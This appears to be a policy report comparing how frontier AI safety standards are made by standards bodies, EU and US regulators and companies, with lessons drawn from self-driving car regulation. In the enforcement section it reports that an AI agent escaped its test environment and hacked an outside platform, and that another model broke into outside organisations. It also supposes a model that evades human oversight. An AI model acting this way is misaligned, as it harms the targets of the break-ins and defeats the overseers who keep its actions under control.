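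NIST's early subjects were documentation for models and datasets, and methods for testing AI. In July 2025 it published an outline of its draft on testing for comment. The outline covered how to plan and run tests of AI systems in general, and did not set pass marks for dangerous capabilities. Committees usually take three years to publish a standard, so even if one had taken up the finished text at the end of 2025, the standard would be due at the end of 2028.

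In a separate document, NIST has drafted guidelines that are much closer to frontier developers' concerns. They cover managing misuse risk from "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could also help an attacker. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. It advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure the risk and manage it before release. But the guidelines are voluntary and come from a government institute, so they have neither a standards committee's consensus nor the force of regulation.

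SC 42 has opened projects on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and on assessing systems that generate text. Common methods would make it easier to compare companies' results. But neither SC 42 nor NIST has published a consensus standard that specifies which results should stop the release of a frontier model.

### Europe's late standards

The best-documented example of consensus bodies writing AI standards is the work of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. In May 2023, the European Commission asked them to write standards by April 2025 for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, rather than for frontier models as such. A joint committee, JTC 21, took on the work.

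The European Commission based its request for standards on the technical areas in its proposal for an AI Act. The final text of the law appeared only in July 2024, nine months before the standards were due. In April 2025 CEN-CENELEC said the standards would be ready in 2026, as Euronews (2025) reported, but in June the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to August 2025.

That October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, it would skip the final vote. The new target was the last quarter of 2026.

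The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and came out in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, says it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. That was 41 months after the original request. The rest of the requested standards were still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*.

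By then legislators had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July, moved the start for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws from August 2027 to August 2028. Late standards helped to delay these duties by 12 to 16 months. Anyone who would rather not comply with a future law has a reason to let the drafting run late, although the legislators did not accuse anyone of doing so.

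#### How much of the delay was the committee's fault?

Some of the delay came from the consensus process itself. EN 18286 had not yet reached its public enquiry when the emergency measures came in mid-October 2025, 29 months after the request, so most of the time had gone on drafting rather than formal voting. By moving the six late drafts to a smaller group, the technical boards in effect conceded that large open groups were too slow to agree on a text.

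But the unfinished law also delayed the standards. JTC 21 had hoped to reuse international work where it could, and ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for quality management. In May 2024, however, the EU's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* by the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith. Europe therefore needed its own quality management standard.

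The Act also gave the engineers no numerical limit on acceptable risk, as Levy and Perl point out. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and specify the conditions in which a system will operate. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's real failure rate. They demonstrate the idea on an automatic braking system. The method counts a system's own errors but leaves out deliberate attacks, so it would suit car brakes much better than a chatbot that somebody is trying to trick into designing a weapon. Still, if the law had set a target for braking failures, a committee could have limited its debate to how to measure them.

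The subject is also difficult. Engineers have far more experience testing whether a machine will crush a hand than whether software will treat job applicants fairly. AI has also changed while the standards were being drafted. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes a system with clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk in use. Agents that choose their own tools and carry out long tasks fit that assumption badly, and they became common only after legislators wrote the Act.

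Public authorities were late too. In the Omnibus, the legislators attributed the postponement to missing standards, to national governments that had not set up their supervisory authorities, and to missing guidance and "common specifications". The Commission can adopt these technical rules itself when harmonised standards are unavailable, but it did not have this fallback ready in time.

The committee's defenders have a good answer to the complaint that it was slow. EN 18286 took two years from the final text of the Act to publication, about a year less than the average ISO standard takes, though the Commission's original timetable had allowed nine months. Faster drafting would also have meant hearing fewer people. CEN-CENELEC says JTC 21 has had the widest participation of any European AI standards work, with small firms, academics and charities as well as industry. The consumer organisation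 ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

The defence is weaker for the emergency measures. Several members of the technical committee warned that these could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. CEN-CENELEC calls the measures exceptional and temporary, and answered that the small group's drafts would still go to the working groups for comment and then to a public enquiry. However, if a draft skips the final vote, the committee will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A serious flaw spotted during the enquiry could therefore remain in the published standard, and the standard could perhaps be cited in the Official Journal, before anyone corrects it.

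The process is also only partly open to outsiders. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub, a British programme that follows AI standards, wrote that understanding JTC 21's work clearly had required insider access to meetings, or piecing together fragments of minutes and draft work programmes. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

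By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, which include frontier AI. It points developers to its Code of Practice, although the code gives no presumption of conformity. If the Commission made a request in January 2027, and the work took as long as the period between the final text of the Act and the citation of EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for these models would take effect in spring 2029.

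## What have regulators required of frontier developers, and who drafted the rules?

Legislators began to regulate frontier models before any consensus body had finished a standard for them, so they had to decide how much detail to put into law, and most put in very little. The EU and several American states expect large developers to have a safety framework but leave most of its contents to the developer. In 2026, the US federal government instead delayed individual models under criteria that it did not publish.

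### Principles and rules

A regulator can set a principle, such as requiring developers to make their models safe and secure, or a rule, such as requiring them to test for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. A rule gives developers certainty and is easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether they followed the protocol. But it can go out of date quickly and encourages box-ticking. A principle adapts better to new technology and suits a regulator who doesn't yet know which conduct would best prevent harm, but it gives developers less certainty and is harder to enforce.

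If a 2023 rule had required developers to test whether a chatbot's answers helped novices hack, a company could have passed the test and still built an agent that broke into another firm's servers on its own. A duty to prevent serious harm to outsiders would have covered both dangers, but the company and the regulator might have argued for months about what the duty required.

A single law can combine principles and rules. A deadline for reporting incidents, such as 72 hours, can be a rule from the start because checking it doesn't require understanding the model. For most other requirements, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and adding rules as knowledge grows, provided that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply and governments urgently build up their own capacity.

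The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. Four are that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. The other three are that regulators have limited expertise and information, that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can handle the uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that someone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules.

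The most doubtful claim is that regulators are better at judging standards than drafting them. An official who can't design a good test may also fail to notice that a company's test is bad. Still, an official who reviews several companies' frameworks can ask why one company tests for a danger that another ignores, but this requires staff and the power to demand an answer. A government that adopts the principles without the oversight largely leaves the companies to regulate themselves.

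### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act states principles for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It sets the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, and the Commission can designate smaller models case by case, as the American think tank Third Way explains. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model. They must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

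The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that legislators added general-purpose AI late in the negotiations and that the usual standards process could not have met the Act's deadlines, so legislators provided for a code of practice. More than a thousand participants from industry, universities and civil society took part in drafting it, alongside the independent chairs.

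The Act assigns the leading role in drafting to the companies that provide the models and a supporting role to the other participants. Near the end of the drafting, critics complained that several large American developers had enjoyed privileged access and gained disproportionate influence over the text. One of those critics, Amin Oueslati, also co-wrote the article by Gardhouse and colleagues, so its account of the complaint is not independent.

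The safety and security chapter requires a company to send its safety framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. By the time a model goes on the market, the company must also submit a Model Report with its test results and the safeguards it has adopted, although some reports can arrive up to 15 business days late. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this report must describe any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

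The chapter is much less demanding about what counts as safe. It prescribes no particular evaluation methods or safeguards. Companies choose measures they consider "appropriate" or "state of the art" and justify the choice. For AI agents, the code lists possible safeguards, such as ways to identify an agent, but requires none of them and does not cover emergency stops. If a company finds that its model evades human oversight in one test out of ten and wants to release it anyway, it has to report the result, compare it with its own criterion for acceptable risk and explain its decision. The AI Office can disagree, but the code sets no numerical limit that it could cite.

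Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories to the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign and has continued to oppose the code in public, but it must still meet the Act's duties.

### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. This mattered in the spring of 2026, when European officials wanted to examine Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, OpenAI volunteered access to a new model of its own, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Agence Europe later reported that Anthropic had offered the cybersecurity agency access.

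Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

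The European Commission says it will try informal "technical compliance dialogues" first and use its new powers where these are not enough. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers began, and Fortune (2026) reported plans to add 38 people. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This capacity is respectable for a new regulator but modest given that it has to cover every general-purpose model sold in Europe.

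The first reported use of the powers was a set of questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, described in Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* says more than 30 providers received them. In October it emerged that the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their AI systems that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews's reporting, says the office wrote to the companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

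It is unclear whether the Act covers these cases. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some lawyers argue such tests fall under the Act's exemption for research. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. If the lawyers are right, the EU's most powerful AI regulator has no authority over the stage at which the damage happened. The Commission seems prepared to test this. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations.

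### California's duty to follow one's own rules

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, pay for yearly outside audits and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned a group of experts to advise on an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed an approach called "trust but verify". Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the report, in September 2025, a year after the veto.

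SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

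A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Suppose a company's framework promises to add special filters before releasing any model that passes a certain biology test. If the company releases such a model without the filters, the state can fine it. But if it first raises the pass mark above the model's score and publishes the revised framework with a justification, it can release the model without breaking its promise. The law requires the company to explain the change, which it did not have to do before, but no official has to agree with the explanation.

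Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give the best defence of this design in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose their practices and the evidence behind them, so that later laws can be better informed. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

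California has so far done better on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues say that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. For example, SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called a mistake. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Although the law was meant to collect evidence, it did not require companies to report some of the most informative evidence of its first year, and the public learned of the hack because companies chose to disclose it.

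California's attorney general cannot fix such gaps by regulation either. An earlier version of the bill let that office make rules, but the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In September 2026, Newsom ordered agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, noted in mid-November that state law still set no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

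The careers of contributors to the study by Singer and colleagues also suggest that few people do this work and that they move freely between organizations. Since contributing, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI.

### New York, Illinois and Australia

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same text as SB 53, according to Zhang and colleagues. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits.

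Australia announced its plans on 10 November 2026, after the breach of its Medicare portal. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, submit to independent evaluation, report significant incidents quickly, publish their frameworks and keep their practices up to date. A new regulator could penalise them. The government expected to legislate in early 2027 but had not published a bill or settled the penalties, according to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026). The plan is close to California's rules but adds independent evaluation and a dedicated regulator, and these two additions would matter most.

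### Washington acts without published rules

The federal government had no frontier AI statute, so it relied on voluntary agreements, an executive order and trade law. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

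Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's attitude. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help, and Anthropic restricted its release in April. The White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable systems before release, and its economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of a process for releasing models only once they were "proven safe".

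The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was milder. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues emphasise in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order expressly disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement.

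Even so, this is an odd way to set a standard. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the classified criteria, and that nobody will get the usual chance to comment on the criteria. An intelligence agency makes the decision, though one might have expected NIST to make it. The case for keeping the criteria secret is reasonable, since a public list of the hacking skills that most worry the NSA would help attackers. But the administration could publish the procedure without revealing the criteria, and in early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish that too.

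By then the government had shown what could happen to a company outside the voluntary scheme. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. According to CSIS, the directive blocked access for people who were not US citizens. In practice the whole public lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not easily check every user's nationality. The government later lifted the controls. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

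The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The centre, a left-leaning think tank that regularly opposes this president, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same. It objects mainly to the process, because Congress had not authorised such a system, the public could not read the criteria, and the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate defence dispute. Outsiders therefore had no good way to tell a safety decision from a punishment. Anthropic had the same problem when it rewrote its own threshold in February.

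These events count against the common claim that governments are too slow for frontier AI. Officials held back GPT-5.6 and cleared it within 12 days, faster than any consensus body could have circulated a ballot. They did so through pressure and an existing power, and by skipping public consultation. With a published standard, OpenAI would have known what to fix, its competitors would have known what to expect, and a court could have checked the decision against it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and judicial review. That could keep most of the speed if officials had criteria ready before the next model like Mythos.

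### How much came from the companies?

The European and Californian texts look less like inventions once they are set beside what developers were already doing.

| Requirement | Company practice beforehand | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Common at leading developers since 2023–24 | Yes, sent to the AI Office | Yes, published |
| Set capability thresholds | Common | Company chooses its own | Company describes its own |
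| State an acceptable level of risk | Rare | Company writes its own criteria | No |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Common | Yes, by methods the company justifies | Company describes its methods |
| Protect model weights | Common | Yes | Company describes its measures |
| Publish or file a report on each model | Common, but sometimes late | Filed with the AI Office | Published |
| Use outside evaluators | Optional | Expected, with exemptions | Company discloses whether it did |
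| Report serious incidents to government | In some frameworks | Yes | Yes, with deadlines |
| Be able to shut a model down | Not a standard commitment | No specific measure | Dropped after SB 1047 |
| Pay a penalty for breaches | None | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

Where companies already shared a practice, the law generally adopted it and let them decide its content. Public authorities mostly added accountability measures, namely compulsory reports to government, whistleblower protections and fines. CSIS found the same pattern across nine texts, including six state bills, the EU code and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine include a framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS concludes that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice"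 became law.

Legislators may have copied what already worked, or companies may have blocked what they disliked. The drafting history offers some evidence that companies blocked provisions. California's SB 53 gained a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025, but the final text left it out. A similar clause in New York's bill met what CSIS calls fierce opposition and was removed before the governor signed. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that California's law had been weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. But companies have not won everywhere. Illinois passed compulsory audits, and the EU code covers harmful manipulation even though OpenAI had stopped tracking it.

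Supporters of the borrowing can point out that a practice several companies already follow is at least feasible. Making it law also binds developers that never volunteered, which reduces the commercial advantage of being careless. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, because it holds developers to their own safety commitments. Schuett and colleagues would probably agree with that starting point, though they would want much closer oversight than California has.

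Critics answer that a company can meet such a law by promising very little. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contrasted the Californian law with New York's bill as the legislature had passed it. That bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, whatever their own frameworks allowed. ARI also wanted federal agencies to have the power to start formal standard-setting and make companies follow the resulting standards. A month later New York's governor signed a version that closely followed SB 53.

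The critics are right that a law rewards vagueness if it fines companies for breaking their own promises but sets no minimum for those promises. It is much easier for the attorney general to prove that a developer broke a commitment to a precise test and pass mark than a commitment to "appropriate" safeguards. California's low maximum fine weakens the incentive to be vague, but only because it weakens the whole law. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $300 million under the EU's rules, but only up to $1 million for a violation in California.

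Legislators had reason to consult the companies' frameworks, which were the only worked examples available, but they could have copied the procedure and still written the minimum standard themselves. New York's first bill did roughly that with the word "unreasonable". The word is vague, but a court, rather than the company, would have interpreted it.

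## What does the record of autonomous vehicles show?

Self-driving cars have a longer safety record than frontier AI. Companies have tested them on public roads since the 2010s, and developers, consensus bodies and regulators have each written safety standards for them. Their failures are also easier to count, because police usually file a report after a serious crash.

### Certification by the maker or approval by the state

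In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal vehicle safety standards under a 1966 statute, and carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet them. No official has to approve a new model before it goes on sale. NHTSA tests some vehicles afterwards and can order a recall if a vehicle fails to meet a standard or has a safety defect.

NHTSA's chief counsel said the federal standards "were written for vehicles with human drivers", according to CDLLife's *NHTSA wants vehicle safety standards written for human drivers to be updated*. The standards cover brakes, mirrors and wipers but include no test of whether software can drive. A company can therefore add its own driving system to an ordinary car without breaking any federal standard, but it would break one by leaving out the brake pedal. Transport Topics reported that General Motors stopped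 work in 2024 on the Origin, a driverless vehicle without some manual controls, partly because of regulatory uncertainty.

European countries and many others require approval before sale. Under UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, a maker must satisfy a national authority before selling a car that can keep its lane on a motorway without the driver's attention. The original version applied only up to 60 km/h, and it set an exact pass mark for what happens when a slower car cuts in. The system must avoid a collision if

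time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds,

as long as the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The 6 m/s² stands for firm braking, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes bite. If a car cuts in while travelling 10 metres per second slower, the formula gives 1.18 seconds, so the system must cope with any gap longer than about 12 metres. Regulators could be this precise because the task was so narrow. Later amendments raised the speed limit to 130 km/h, but the regulation never covered a robotaxi in a city.

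Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 first sets the acceptable level of risk. Ministers must publish safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is a higher bar than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or tired. Ministers then authorise vehicles individually or by type, and a named company is responsible for how each one drives. Withholding safety information from the authorities can be a crime. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

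### New rules in 2025 and 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires the maker to have a safety management system and present a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. "Unreasonable" is much vaguer than the cut-in formula because it has to cover every kind of driving.

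The forum's experts also drafted a parallel text for countries that don't use UN approvals, including the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it calls for simulation, track tests and road tests, and for monitoring after the vehicle goes into service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country must put such a text into effect through its own rule-making.

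American regulators have so far spent more effort removing requirements than adding them. NHTSA proposed three changes in September 2025. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from having to display the selected gear. That June, the agency began to drop the brake pedal requirement for such cars, while keeping the rules on stopping distance. These changes are sensible, since nobody in such a car needs a brake pedal, but they do not set a standard for how well the car must drive.

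A rule on how the vehicles drive is at a much earlier stage. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule-making that would ask the public how to assess automated driving, with the eventual aim of objective and repeatable tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that in July 2026, after a series of mishaps, the administration was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. The administration promoted wider use before this work was finished. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported that a federal plan in October laid out how automated vehicles, including trucks, could move beyond limited deployments.

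States have filled some of the gap. California has required permits for testing since 2014, and in April 2026 it added stricter duties on safety cases and reporting (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). Other states, including Arizona, required very little.

### What self-assessment missed in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

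The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path. It also couldn't anticipate a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected that a collision was imminent. It did not brake for another second, because Uber had programmed a pause to avoid reacting to false alarms. By then it was too late to avoid her, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe.

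Uber had disabled or neglected other protections. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off to prevent possible radar interference. The operator was streaming a video on her phone. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the company had no safety department. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

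NHTSA's approach at the time resembled a voluntary version of California's AI law. The agency listed 12 safety topics and encouraged developers to submit a self-assessment covering them, but it didn't evaluate any of the submissions. By the time of the crash report, 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* gave a later count of 23 out of 66, and quoted a crash investigator who called some of the documents "marketing brochures".

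The guidance mostly covered the right topics, including object detection and the interface between car and operator, both of which mattered in the Tempe crash. But it gave little idea of what would be good enough. For example, it only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the operator's attention was "reasonable and appropriate". The investigators recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

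Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash. It had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second operator back in the car and installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away. Uber evidently had the skill to make these changes, but before the crash it seems to have had no one with both the authority and the incentive to insist on them.

### What Waymo can demonstrate

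The robotaxi company Waymo reflects much better on developers. It publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | 92% fewer |
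| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | 83% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% fewer |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records for the same areas, leave out freeways and are weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It doesn't adjust the other two rows, which probably makes its own record look slightly worse than it should. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reported similar results from an update to March 2026 covering more than 220 million miles.

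The 92% reduction means about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 38. The gap is far too large to be luck, but three crashes are too few to learn much about how the system fails at its worst. The data on deaths are even more limited. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would probably have caused only about two over the same distance.

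An outside study broadly supports Waymo's claims. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, very close to Waymo's figure. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was smaller, at 68% overall, 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. A company that chooses its own measure can therefore choose a flattering one, although it is reasonable for Waymo to emphasise injuries.

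Even this evidence depends partly on a regulator. Waymo took its crash counts from reports that federal rules require it to file, and it disclosed its mileage voluntarily. Other companies don't disclose their mileage, so the institute couldn't calculate crash rates for them. Waymo's comparison also came after its cars had driven millions of miles in traffic, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to allow the first cars on the road.

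### UL 4600 and the safety case

Underwriters Laboratories, an American consensus standards body, tried to answer that earlier question with UL 4600, published in April 2020 as the first standard devoted to the safety of fully autonomous vehicles. Two existing car standards covered parts of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with electronic faults, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Neither required a developer to show that a whole vehicle was safe with no driver to take over.

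UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a method that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The developer makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. In *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023), Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, gave the example of a car that avoids pedestrians by steering around those it has detected, or by stopping if it can't.

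The developer would then need evidence for both parts, such as track tests of steering and stopping. A good assessor would notice that the argument covers only pedestrians the car has *detected*, and would ask about people the software misses or mistakes for something else, which was the fault in Uber's car. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Koopman as saying, "We're not standardizing the product." The standard's 281 pages concentrate on the quality of the safety argument and don't prescribe a design or a particular set of tests.

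The first edition took 13 months from its public draft in March 2019, compared with an average of three years for an ISO standard. One reason for the speed may be that the committee had a main author and a draft to react to. New editions followed in 2022 and 2023. The committee's voting members included manufacturers, universities, insurers, government agencies and a consumer group, from countries including the US, Germany and China, according to The Robot Report. Anyone could take part in revisions as a non-voting stakeholder.

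No American law required companies to use the standard when it came out, and using it doesn't oblige them to show anyone the safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's principal contributors, explains that a developer needs an independent assessor but can appoint one from inside the company. Feakins and colleagues warn that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", an exercise in approving what the company has already decided. That is an obvious risk when the assessor works for the company and the assessment stays private.

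UL 4600 also wouldn't have fully addressed the crash in Tempe, because it was meant for finished vehicles and the crash investigators didn't expect it to give comprehensive guidance on testing. Another consensus body, SAE, had published guidelines for road tests in March 2015, three years before the crash. They covered operator training and oversight, two of Uber's main failings, but they were voluntary too.

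### The crash-reporting order and the Cruise case

In June 2021 NHTSA used its existing investigative powers to order named companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The version in force from 2023 gave them one day to report specified crashes and required them to update the report on the tenth day and again when new facts emerged. The report had to describe events before, during and after the crash. At first, even a scraped undercarriage could count as a crash. In 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold and extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five.

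The order's hardest test came in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car, and fled. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but still ran her over, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

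A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 of the company's employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Some of them briefed NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the mayor's office that day. They planned to play a video of the whole crash rather than describe the crash themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

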